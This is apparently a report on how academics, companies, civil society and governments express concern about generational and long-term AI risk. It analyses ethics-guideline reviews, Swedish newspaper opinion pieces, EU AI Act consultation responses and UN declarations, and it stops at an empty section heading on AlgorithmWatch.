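# Concern about generational and long-term AI risk among academics, companies and civil society

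## What counts as a generational or long-term AI risk

Some harms from artificial intelligence (AI) appear immediately, such as when a hiring program rejects qualified women or a chatbot reveals private data. Other possible harms would take decades to unfold, or would come only from systems that nobody has built yet. Writers on AI ethics and policy usually call these "long-term" risks, though the term has several meanings. "Generational risk" is a more specific term for a possible harm from AI that builds up, persists or is passed on over roughly 25 years or more, so that people not yet born bear much of it.

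AI is already widely used. OpenAI counts more than 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Census Bureau data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* show that 25.0% of American businesses with employees reported using AI in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put the share higher, at 69%, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, though its sample and questions were different.

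A review of 200 AI ethics guidelines found few documents from universities, companies or civil society that gave AI's effects on later generations as their main concern. Routine statistics on AI also have short horizons. The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), and Yotzov and colleagues asked executives to look three years ahead. Both horizons fall far short of 25 years, but neither survey was designed to measure worry about the future, so they aren't evidence of how much of it there is.

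### Four senses of "long-term"

Part of the puzzle may be that "long-term" can describe the kind of AI involved, with the risk coming from AI more capable than today's. Writers who use the term this way usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, which is far more capable than people at nearly all of them. American officials have recently begun to use "superintelligence" differently. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison 2026) reports that since 19 October 2026 the Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", where it previously said AI, for jobs such as marketing and customer service. The Bureau attributes the change to an executive order. A shop's customer-service bot therefore counts as superintelligence in the official American sense, but it is nothing like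 the superintelligence that matters for long-term risk.

The word can also describe when the harm appears. Suppose junior doctors rely on one of today's ordinary diagnostic programs from their first year of training. The damage shows only when the older doctors retire and the hospital has nobody who can work without the program.

A third sense concerns how long the harm lasts, whenever it starts. A fourth is that the harm can't be undone, as with extinction. This is a stronger condition than lasting a long time, because a wrong entry in a credit file may follow a family for decades even though a clerk could correct it at any time.

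A risk can be long-term in one of these senses but not in another. If an advanced system cut off a city's electricity for a week in 2060, the harm would come late and from a future system, but it would last only a week. A model on sale this year that helped a ruling party to entrench itself would involve present technology and cause harm early, with effects that might last for generations.

Effects that appear late are often hard to reverse. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is well developed, and by the time they are clear, it is often too late to change them. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* therefore recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead, when current research trends still provide some basis for prediction and the effects may not yet be entrenched.

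### Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through earlier definitions and found that "near-term" and "long-term" often did not measure the same thing, even within one text. Miles Brundage, in a 2017 guide to working in AI policy, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced. A White House report of 2016 wrote of the "long-term concerns of AGI", as if the two were one subject. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions:

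- Capabilities: whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to study effects that researchers understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to study effects of every size or to give priority to the very large.

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. The first two concern time, while the other two have more to do with why a researcher picks one problem over another. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, argued from certainty when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. Open Philanthropy, a funder, argued from extremity when it said that, other things equal, it was more interested in developments that would affect more people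 and affect them more deeply.

The distinction between capabilities and impacts is the most useful one because it draws attention to the long-term effects of AI systems that already exist, which the usual vocabulary obscures. Injustice in today's algorithms might lead to lasting inequality, and applications that need a great deal of personal data might change what people expect of privacy. A reader who takes "long-term" to mean superintelligence will overlook both. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research in or near this area because, in 2020, others had neglected it.

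They also give an example from 2016, when the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. Etzioni cited survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case never depended on its coming soon. Etzioni's evidence about timing therefore did not address how severe the risk was. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

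The scheme has no separate dimension for duration or reversibility, which leaves a gap for generational risk. Prunkl and Whittlestone do include "how long-lasting" the consequences are among the ideas that people conflate under "long-term", and they mention irreversible inequality. But duration matters here because a harm can affect people not yet born only if it starts after their birth or lasts until then. The table below therefore adds a column for duration. Its entries are rough judgements, and several are disputed.

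| Example | Capabilities | Timing of impact | Certainty | Extremity | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by a future system | Far beyond today's | Years or decades away; could be sudden | Speculative | The maximum | Permanent |
| Values or power fixed in place for generations | Today's might suffice; advanced AI would make it easier | Could start early; most of the harm falls later | Speculative | A whole society, or all of them | As long as the arrangement holds |
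| Gradual loss of human skill and control | Today's suffice for a start | Builds up over years and decades | Early steps observable, end point uncertain | Small at each step, possibly very large in sum | Reversible early, harder once nobody remembers the old way |
| Environmental burdens passed on | Today's | Begins now and continues for decades | Physical causes fairly well understood, AI's future share less so | Moderate for AI taken alone | Long; some damage is permanent |

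Only extinction fully fits the popular picture of a long-term AI risk, though its timing is uncertain. Environmental burdens do not depend on further advances in AI. The loss of skill and control is an accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms add up and interact until institutions or human control fail. Some researchers call this end point gradual disempowerment.

### Existential risk and longtermism

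An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if people survived, so the worst case of values or power becoming fixed is also an existential risk.

Much of the interest in such risks comes from longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word around 2017. They argue that future people matter morally as much as people alive today, that there may be very many of them, and that people now can affect how their lives go. Strong longtermism holds that the long-term future is *the* key priority of our time. Critics often dispute the claim that people now can affect how future lives go, on the grounds that nobody can foresee the effects of an action over centuries.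 Longtermists answer that a few events are exceptions. If humanity dies out, or one set of values becomes impossible to dislodge, the later effects are predictable because the situation no longer changes.

People don't have to be longtermists to fear extinction, however, because it would kill everyone alive. Whether it would also wrong future generations is a philosophical question, because those people would never exist. On the total view in population ethics, which counts the creation of happy lives as a good, the loss of those lives would be enormous. Someone who counts only harms to people who exist at some time would see billions of deaths but no generational harm. So a scientist's or company's warning about extinction does not by itself show concern for later generations.

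### A future system need not be a distant one

The date matters because the heads of leading AI companies expect very advanced systems soon. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had forecast that by 2026 or 2027 a model would do everything a person can do at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said the exact timing was hard to know but did not think the forecast would prove "that far off", according to Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026). Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, kept to his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, according to Infobae's *El debate que sacudió Davos* (2026).

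Amodei and Hassabis differ in both their dates and their reasons. Amodei expects a loop in which models write code and help with AI research, which speeds up the next generation of models. Hassabis agreed that progress in coding and mathematics had been quick, but thought the natural sciences would go more slowly because someone has to check results by physical experiment.

Expert surveys have given later dates than the Davos forecasts. MIT Technology Review Insights' *The road to artificial general intelligence* (2025), a sponsored article produced with the chip designer Arm, cites one that estimated a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people in every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The gap is partly due to definitions. "Every possible task" is a harder test than Nobel-level work in many fields, and the same article cites aggregate forecasts with at least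 a 50% chance of several AGI milestones by 2028. The gap is also partly due to the survey's age. It predates the systems of 2026, and the article says expected time horizons for AGI shrank from 50 years at the launch of the language model GPT-3 to five years by the end of 2024. Amodei and Hassabis run companies that gain from the belief that AGI is close, which is a reason for caution about their dates, though it does not make them wrong.

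Even the slower estimate puts such AI in 2047, which is 21 years from 2026 and within the 25 years that define a generational risk. A large share of the people now alive can expect to be alive then.

The same danger can change its label over time. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote a 2019 text by Edward Parson and colleagues that contrasts AI applications already in use or imminent with "the existential risks of extreme AI advances", and their table puts the existential risks in the "long-term" column. In Infobae's account of Davos seven years later, Amodei and Hassabis put AGI one to five years away and called the present a "technological adolescence" critical for the survival of the species. Extinction would be equally permanent in either case, but the expected date had moved. Searching documents for the phrase "long-term" may therefore miss those that express the most alarm, and counting every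 mention of extinction as long-term concern may include fears about the next five years.

### Whose concern, and how to measure it

This report covers academics, companies that build or use AI, and civil society, which here means campaign groups, charities, unions, professional associations and other organisations outside government and business. Governments serve as a contrast because they can bind the other groups by law. These groups overlap. For example, the AI Now Institute was a university body when it published its 2018 report, but much of its work would suit a campaign group. Prunkl and Whittlestone class the institute's work as squarely concerned with the immediate effects of current systems.

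Concern is harder to identify than membership. The simplest measure is what people say in a guideline, an open letter or a survey answer. Such statements are easy to make and collect, but they depend on the question. In *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), Germany's Federal Statistical Office (Destatis) reports why some firms had considered AI but did not use it. Firms could choose several reasons, and 65% named a lack of knowledge, 61% data protection and privacy, and 27% ethical considerations. None of the published reasons mentions later generations, which is unsurprising in a survey about obstacles to adoption.

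Asking people which risk they rank first is more demanding than asking whether each risk is serious, because they have to choose. Someone who rates extinction, fraud and discrimination all as serious may still rank fraud first.

Conduct is the most demanding test of concern, including where people spend money, which dangers they test for, and what they delay or refuse to release, but it also needs interpretation. Hindustan Times reported that Hassabis said at Davos that a somewhat slower pace of AI development would be good. According to Infobae, he stressed in the same discussion that Google DeepMind had recovered a start-up mentality to speed up its cycles of innovation. His concern may be too weak to govern his conduct, but it is equally possible that he thinks a company that slows down alone only gives the lead to another, and that he called for minimum safety standards agreed worldwide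 for that reason.

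## What AI ethics guidelines and official documents say about the long term

Hundreds of sets of AI principles have been published, and they are the easiest statements of concern to collect. *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a paper on whether such principles take account of animals, lists technology companies, governments, professional bodies, think tanks and academic groups among the organisations that have written them. Most of the documents give fairly general advice on how to design and run AI systems.

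*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reports that few AI ethics guidelines make the long term their main concern. The paper covers this in only a few sentences, as the study was designed mainly to identify which ethical principles organisations around the world agree on, not to measure concern for later generations. Corrêa's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2023), omits the finding and instead points out how seldom guidelines mention sustainability and labour rights. The finding also depends heavily on how the team defined its categories.

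### How the review worked

The team started with 167 guidelines from a public inventory kept by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, and 90 from Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles (LAIP), a public Chinese platform. After removing duplicates, the team searched the web for more, using phrases such as "Artificial Intelligence Principles" and "Robotics Ethics". It kept documents in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish, and ended with 200 from 37 countries, dated 2014 to 2022.

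The review counted recommendations, policy frameworks, codes of conduct, practical guides and some legal texts as guidelines, whether they were about data science, robotics or AI in the narrow sense. It excluded academic papers on AI ethics. Its "academic" documents are therefore guidelines from universities and research institutes, and its results can't show what scholars write about in their research.

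Team members divided the documents among themselves to read, translated them where necessary, and recorded each one's institution, country, year and ethical principles. One member then went through all 200 again to apply the same criteria throughout, and the team settled doubtful cases by consensus. The team also labelled each document by its content, the form of regulation it proposed, whether that regulation would be legally binding, and its "impact scope".

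Impact scope means the dangers that the coders thought had motivated the document. Each document could have only one of three labels, which Corrêa and colleagues call "short-termism", "long-termism" and "short-termism and long-termism". The table uses simpler names.

| Label | Definition | Examples the team gives | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Mainly problems with current AI | Discrimination, opacity, privacy, legal accountability | 47% |
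| Combined | Short-term problems, plus the medium- and long-term effects of adopting AI now | Interference in democracy, autonomous weapons, existential risks, environmental sustainability, lost jobs, outdated schooling | 52% |
| Long-term | Mainly problems that future AI systems may bring | Sentient AI, misaligned AGI, superintelligence, existential risks | 1.5% |

"Misaligned" AGI is AGI whose goals conflict with what people want. The paper gives the long-term share as 2% in its results and 1.5% in its discussion, a difference due to rounding.

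### What the percentages come to in documents

Three documents are 1.5% of 200. The remaining 197 must be either 93 short-term and 104 combined, or 94 short-term and 103 combined, because only those splits round to 47% and 52%.

Corrêa and colleagues associate long-term impacts with academic institutions (66%) and non-profit organisations (33%). These percentages must be shares of the three documents with the long-term label, so two came from academic institutions and one from a non-profit. They can't be shares of all the documents each type of institution produced, because academic institutions produced 25 (12.5% of the sample), and two thirds of those would be 16 or 17 documents, more than the three that have the label.

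Two of the 25 academic guidelines (8%) and one of the 32 from non-profits (about 3%) had the long term as their main concern. None did among the 48 from companies, the 48 from governments and the 34 from the group that the review calls civil society organisations and NGOs.

The paper also reports that companies wrote 33% of the short-term documents, or 31, and governments wrote 28% of the combined ones, or 29. Neither group wrote any long-term documents, so subtracting these counts from each group's total gives the number of combined documents from companies and short-term documents from governments.

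| Who issued the document | Total | Short-term | Combined | Long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 48 | 19 | 29 | 0 |
| Companies | 48 | 31 | 17 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 104 | 43 or 44 | 57 or 58 | 3 |

These counts were reconstructed from rounded percentages, without recounting the documents. They assume that every sector percentage is a share of the documents with a given label, which is the only possible reading of the long-term percentages. The dataset is public, as *Nkluge-correa/worldwide_AI-ethics* (2023), so the documents could be recounted, which would also separate universities from campaign groups in the last row.

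If the reconstruction is right, the more interesting difference is between companies and everyone else. About 35% of company guidelines looked beyond current problems, compared with 60% of government guidelines and nearly 60% of the rest. In a random sample, a gap that large between groups of this size would be unlikely to arise by chance. These documents aren't a random sample, but the gap still rests on dozens of them, whereas the apparent academic lead rests on two.

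The non-profit figure could depend entirely on how one document was classified. OpenAI's 2018 charter is entirely about AGI. It is one of the 27 sets of principles that Zeng, Lu and Huangfu collected for the LAIP platform (*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, 2018), so it is probably among the 200 as well. Zeng's team filed it under industry, but noted that OpenAI called itself "a non-profit AI research company". If Corrêa's team gave the charter the long-term label, it counted towards either the non-profit or the company figure depending on how the coder understood OpenAI's legal status.

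### Does a share of 1.5% show neglect?

The review labelled a document long-term only if it was mainly about future systems and had little to offer on current ones, which is a strange thing to expect of a guideline. The Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, are among the best-known statements of concern about advanced AI. They warn about self-improving AI and an arms race, but they also ask for transparency when AI is involved in judicial decisions. Under the review's definitions they would seem to belong with the combined documents, in the same category as a guideline that mentions retraining workers. The review gives existential risk as an example under both labels, so a count of long-term documents will leave out documents from some of the people most worried about extinction.

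The labels also use different criteria. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated how advanced an AI system is from how far away its effects are. The long-term label depends on how advanced the system is, because it requires problems from future systems, while the combined label depends on how far away the effects are and includes the later effects of adopting AI now. Suppose a teachers' union published a guideline entirely about pupils who, after thirty years of AI tutoring, could no longer teach the next generation. The guideline would clearly express concern about generational risk, but it could not get the long-term label because the tutoring software already exists. The low figure is therefore partly a result of the definition, which excludes slow harms from present AI.

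The 52% isn't evidence of widespread concern for later generations either. Election interference and autonomous weapons are problems that people alive now would face. Job losses could last for a generation or be over in five years. A document received the label if it raised any issue of this kind alongside current problems, whether in one sentence or ten pages. From the labels alone, the share of guidelines that seriously address generational risk could be anywhere from almost nothing to a little over half.

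Some guidelines may also guard against a generational harm without mentioning one. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues reviewed 36 documents and found that 69% called for human control of technology, according to a summary by Corrêa and colleagues. A hospital that keeps doctors in charge of diagnosis for the sake of today's patients will also preserve the skill of diagnosis. This counts as concern for the future if concern is judged by effect, but the impact-scope label is based on motive.

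The paper does not report how often two readers would have chosen the same label, and because one person made the final pass, that person's habits affect every document. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that some of their categories remain open to interpretation. If five combined documents belonged under long-term, the share would rise from 1.5% to 4%, which is still very low. The claim that few guidelines are exclusively about future AI is therefore robust to a fair amount of coding error, but the ranking of sectors is not.

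The age of the sample is a bigger limitation. Of the 200 documents, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, and 61 from 2018 alone. Most organisations in the sample were therefore writing before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and long before company heads were predicting AGI within a few years. The review is good evidence of what guideline writers had in mind around 2018, but it can't show whether their views have changed since.

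Corrêa and colleagues suggest that events may have influenced which principles guidelines emphasized in those years. In 2016 journalists reported that COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending, wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had used people's personal data for political advertising without their consent. Over the same period, the most-cited principle changed from accountability in 2017 to transparency in 2018. If the suggestion is right, it would help explain why guidelines neglect slow harms such as a gradual loss of skill, which happen without a single event to prompt a guideline.

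The "worldwide" sample is also geographically uneven. Thirteen countries account for 77% of the documents, with 58 documents from the United States alone and one from Africa. The team attributes such gaps partly to working in five languages and partly to its focus on guidelines, since countries may express the same concerns in other forms. For example, it cites a count of 17 African Union members with data-protection laws, which a search for AI principles would not find.

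Mentioning extinction or climate change in a voluntary guideline does not oblige an organisation to do anything about it. About 98% of the documents offered guidance without legal force, and only 4.5% proposed binding rules (a document could do both). Even among government documents, only 9 of 48 (18.7%) proposed binding rules.

### Sustainability as a measure of concern for later generations

Of the 17 principles in the review, sustainability comes closest to concern for people not yet born. Corrêa and colleagues write that it can be read as a form of "intergenerational justice", in which those who develop AI must consider the welfare of future generations. Their definition covers lasting consequences in general, including harm to the environment and non-human life.

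Sustainability is among the least-mentioned principles in the documents, along with labour rights and truthfulness. A principle needed more than ten citations to have its own category, so sustainability had more than ten. For comparison, the team collected 137 descriptions of privacy, and 78% of the documents cited reliability or safety.

An earlier review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found sustainability in 14 of 84 AI ethics guidelines (17%), compared with 73 for transparency and 68 for justice or fairness. Sustainability was among the least common of the eleven principles the review identified.

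Even 17% may overstate concern for later generations. Jobin and colleagues counted a document if it used terms such as "environment", "energy" or "resources". A company's promise to make its data centres more efficient would have qualified, even though the company might only have wanted to lower its electricity bill. The later reviewers made the connection with future people, which a guideline can leave out when it cites sustainability. A count of sustainability could also miss documents that discuss later generations under dignity, education or solidarity.

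Still, this evidence is more relevant to generational risk than the 1.5%, because environmental damage from computing doesn't depend on AGI and was already under way when these organisations wrote. Most guidelines left out energy and hardware too, which suggests that their writers didn't avoid the long term only because superintelligence seemed speculative. Corrêa and colleagues connect this omission with a wider reluctance to discuss the harms of current AI. Thilo Hagendorff noticed the same reluctance in a 2020 review of 21 prominent guidelines. He found that they said little about several awkward subjects, including labour rights, technological unemployment, military use, disinformation, AGI safety and existential risk.

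### Other counts, earlier and later

Zeng and colleagues used a different method and reached a similar result five years earlier. They studied 27 sets of principles, 13 from academia, non-profits and NGOs, 4 from governments and 10 from industry. They chose keywords for ten topics, one of which was AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI), then used a word-embedding model trained on news text to add words with similar meanings to each list. They counted a set of principles as covering a topic if it contained any word on that topic's list.

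A single use of "superintelligence" would count as coverage, yet most of the 27 did not cover AGI or superintelligence. Zeng and colleagues recommended long-term planning for both so that society could prepare for the risks. They also warned that low coverage may mean only that an organisation chose a different emphasis.

Keyword searches can misclassify what a document says. A warning about machines escaping human control would count under safety if it never used the expected terms, and a sentence calling AGI a fantasy would count as covering AGI. The result supports the claim that early principles neglected advanced AI. It doesn't show whether they neglected the slow effects of ordinary AI, because none of the ten topics concerned the environment or future generations.

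It also isn't fully independent of the later review. Corrêa and colleagues took documents from the LAIP platform, which by then had grown from 27 entries to 90, and the other reviews drew on many of the same well-known texts. This overlap makes the agreement between the four reviews less impressive, although they analyzed the texts in different ways.

There is more material from the years after 2022, but less analysis of this question. *Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, describes a database of 734 AI initiatives from 78 countries and regional organisations as of 2024, more than three times as many as Corrêa's team had. The purpose was to see whether efforts to make AI safe were gaining ground in the global South. Sorting the initiatives by the dangers that motivated them would directly test whether attention has moved since 2018.

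Attention to long-term risk in these documents could have risen or fallen since the review's sample closed. AI developers have since begun to publish safety frameworks, which focus on severe harms from advanced models. But *AI Ethics Guidelines* reports that the production of ethics guidelines has slowed. Organisations with new worries may now express them in laws, technical standards or company policies, which a count of ethics guidelines alone would miss.

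### Four explanations for the low figure

Corrêa and colleagues call the lack of attention alarming, and they offer four possible reasons for it:

- The AI community does not think the problems are real.
- It does not think they are urgent.
- It thinks that other problems are more urgent.
- It does not know about them.

The middle two are close but not the same. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 may see no hurry, while someone who expects it in 2035 may see the hurry but still spend the year on a welfare algorithm that is cutting off people's benefits now. More staff and money would help the second person work on both problems but would make no difference to the first.

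The paper doesn't test these explanations, but it and the earlier reviews contain a few clues. Disbelief certainly existed, since IBM's *Principles for the Cognitive Era* (2017), one of the sets that Zeng and colleagues collected, stated that its "cognitive systems" would "not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". A company that believes this has no reason to plan for a system with aims of its own. Corrêa and colleagues add that people often dismiss terms such as "alignment" and "human-level AI" as not serious. It is unclear how common that attitude was among the other organisations in the sample.

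Ignorance of AGI is a less plausible general explanation for leaving it out. The Asilomar principles and OpenAI's charter were public by 2018 and are in the same collection as the guidelines that omit AGI. People writing principles for a large institution usually read existing ones. A small firm adapting a template, though, might well have known nothing about the subject.

Corrêa and colleagues point out that only about 2% of papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, were related to safety, which they take to show how little attention it receives. Their category included fairness, privacy and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), so it also covered much of the work on present-day harm. If roughly 98% of papers dealt with none of this, researchers at the conference were mostly working on other things, such as making the technology perform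 better. That weakens the idea that more urgent ethical problems, such as discrimination and privacy, had drawn these researchers' attention away from long-term harms.

The people who write guidelines are also mostly not machine-learning researchers. The four explanations concern "the AI community", but governments and companies produced nearly half of the documents, and their lawyers, officials and communications staff often draft them. AI researchers' beliefs about AGI might have little influence on these documents.

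All four explanations are about beliefs, which leaves out at least two other possibilities, the document's purpose and the organisation's self-interest. An organisation that wants to tell its engineers how to handle customer data will leave out long-term risks, even if its directors worry about them. As for self-interest, Corrêa and colleagues observe that industry, facing demands from civil society for regulation, quickly proposed rules for itself. A company in that position responds to the complaints it has received, which are about bias and surveillance and come from people who can sue, vote or shop elsewhere. Future generations can't complain. Self-interest would fit the reconstructed split, in which companies looked beyond current problems less often than anyone else, but so would the simpler explanation that companies write principles for the products they sell.

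### Official texts on future generations

Governments have written documents entirely about future generations. At the Summit of the Future in New York in September 2024, UN member states adopted the Pact for the Future with two annexes, the Declaration on Future Generations and the Global Digital Compact.

The declaration defines future generations as all those that do not yet exist and will inherit the planet. Governments promise in it to safeguard these generations' needs and interests, and to use evidence and foresight to plan further ahead. The promises cover peace, poverty, the climate, education, health and many other areas. The promise most relevant to AI is to harness the benefits of new and emerging technologies and reduce the risks, but it is worded so generally that a government could satisfy it by expanding internet access. The General Assembly is due to review progress during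 the session that begins in 2028.

AI is much more prominent in the Global Digital Compact, which has better international governance of AI as one of its five objectives. In it, governments recognise that emerging technologies create new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known. They also commit to creating an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, both of which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The 40-member panel is to report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI.

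The compact sets no time horizon for the risks that the panel should assess. A yearly report could improve understanding of generational risk if the panel tracked slow changes over many editions, as climate scientists track temperature. It could equally become a review of the newest models.

Neither annex is legally binding, but they show that nearly all governments were willing to acknowledge both duties to people not yet born and unknown risks from new technology. The duties are in one annex and most of the detail on AI is in the other, so an official arguing that a particular AI policy wronged future generations would have to combine the two. Neither annex gives a rule for deciding such a case.

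In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gave Glenn Micallef a portfolio that includes intergenerational fairness and asked him for an Intergenerational Fairness Strategy. The strategy was meant to strengthen communication between generations and ensure that EU policy and lawmaking respect the interests of present and future generations. Her instruction covers all policy, so it applies to AI as it does to pensions or housing. Such a strategy doesn't bind member states as a law would, but it could affect AI more than a separate declaration does if it changes how officials assess proposed laws. An official estimating an AI law's effects on people born in 2050 would need to consider skills, energy use and concentrated power, even if no company or campaign group had raised them.

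## What civil society, academics and politicians argue in public

An ethics guideline has to suit a whole organisation, and most of those that Corrêa and colleagues reviewed predate ChatGPT. Newspaper articles, consultation responses and campaign statements give people more freedom to argue for what they think matters most, and some are recent.

### Opinion articles in Swedish newspapers

In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied who leads the Swedish debate on AI. They searched a newspaper archive for opinion pieces that mentioned AI and were published between 1 January 2000 and 25 October 2023, almost eleven months after ChatGPT came out. Most of the 318 articles they found mentioned AI only in passing, so they kept the 74 that were about it.

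An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist divided the articles between them and put each in one of three categories: no risk, short-term risk or long-term risk. A risk counted only if it was part of the article's core argument. A short-term risk was a concrete problem in the present, such as police using facial recognition that is unreliable because of racial bias in its training data. A long-term risk was a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence. One article in this category accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, on the grounds that ChatGPT was only a small step from AGI.

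| Type of author | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk | Sum of these | Total in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 8 | 14 | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| Industry and academic together | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| NGO | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Political | 0 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 | 74 | 74 |

The last two columns should match, but they differ for every group except academics. Both add up to 74, so the team may have assigned about three articles to different groups in the two counts. The paper states that NGO authors and politicians never wrote about long-term risk, so the zeros are probably right, but the other figures could be off by one or two.

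A small number of academics wrote most of the articles on long-term risk. The paper also sorts academic authors by discipline, apparently counting each author of a joint article separately. Of the 14 entries for long-term risk, four came from mathematics, three each from economics and philosophy, two from neuroscience, and one each from physics and data science. None of the 15 entries for computer scientists or the nine for social scientists were about long-term risk. One person wrote all four mathematics articles. Without that person, the sample might have contained only seven articles on long-term risk in more than two decades.

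NGO authors and politicians wrote no articles about long-term risk, but the samples are small enough that this could be due to chance. About 26% of the academics' articles concerned long-term risk. If NGO authors had been just as likely to write about it, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that none of their ten articles did. For the politicians' 14 articles, the chance is about 1 in 65. Both figures assume that each article is independent of the others, which isn't quite true because one person wrote four of them.

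The study is therefore good evidence of who argued about long-term risk in these newspapers, but weak evidence of how much Swedish NGOs worry about it. Editors choose which articles to print, and Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that academics get published more easily because writing about the subject takes knowledge and confidence. Sorting authors by affiliation can also hide campaigning by academics. Max Tegmark, a Swedish physics professor, initiated the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so an article by him could reasonably count as either academic or NGO.

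The number of articles published rose sharply from January 2023. Most of the growth in articles about risk came from those on short-term risk, while those on long-term risk increased only modestly. Some writers thought the two competed for attention. Six days after *Göteborgs-Posten* printed the Russian roulette article, it printed one whose title translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, one of the study's authors, co-wrote that article, so a colleague coded it.

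These categories, like the labels in Corrêa's review, do not cover slow harms from existing technology. One article warned that young people would find it harder to get a first job as AI took over simpler tasks, but the coding had no category for how that might affect the supply of experienced workers over several decades.

### Responses to the EU's AI Act

Many more organisations responded when the European Commission asked for comments on the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 responses to the 2021 draft, nearly all of the 304 that Tech Monitor counted. They came from AI developers, other businesses, civil society groups, academics, public authorities and private citizens, some of them outside the EU.

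Lavorgna (2024) reports in *Sociotechnical imaginaries of artificial intelligence in EU law making* that many businesses, and a few NGOs and academics, wanted clearer definitions and as little regulation as possible. Other NGOs and academics focused on AI's potential harms and wanted bolder legal limits, although they still considered the technology useful. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, respondents also disagreed about what AI fundamentally is and how far the law should guide its development.

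Neither summary of Bakiner's findings mentions extinction, AGI or later generations. Both are only a few sentences long, so this is weak evidence that the responses ignored these topics. Such an omission would be unsurprising, because the draft law sorted uses of AI by their risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, and people commenting on a draft law usually discuss what is in it.

In an earlier consultation, in 2020, the Commission asked respondents to rate six concerns about AI from 1 to 5: that it might endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make compensation harder to obtain, or be inaccurate. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, analysed 505 submissions from organisations located in the EU. The estimated average ratings were high, at 4.60 for NGOs, 4.39 for academic institutions and 3.92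 for businesses. None of the six concerns was about harm to later generations, so organisations worried about that could have said so only in the written comments.

The comments that Tallberg and colleagues quote are about the present. The Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM), a rights group in Brussels, was "particularly concerned" about AI breaching fundamental rights in "policing and immigration control". It also objected to using AI in public services without democratic oversight or evidence of need. Thales, a French aerospace company, complained that the consultation put the emphasis "more on concerns than on opportunities".

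Politicians in the European Parliament argued along similar lines when they debated the Act in June 2023 and March 2024. Lavorgna studied what they said about crime and security. Members on the centre-right wanted police to be able to use AI to find abducted children and stop terrorists, while members on the left and the Greens warned of surveillance, discrimination and abuses at the EU's borders. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, mentioned "the risk of extinction of the human species because of sentient algorithms". Lavorgna gives this as an example of a general fear, but the fragment doesn't show whether he shared it or was describing other people's.

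Patrick Breyer, who sat with the Greens, came closer to describing a generational risk. He argued that biometric mass surveillance would give "authoritarian governments of the present and the future an unprecedented weapon of oppression". This technology already exists, and a future government could inherit it long after the people who installed it have left office.

### AlgorithmWatch's case against making AGI the focus

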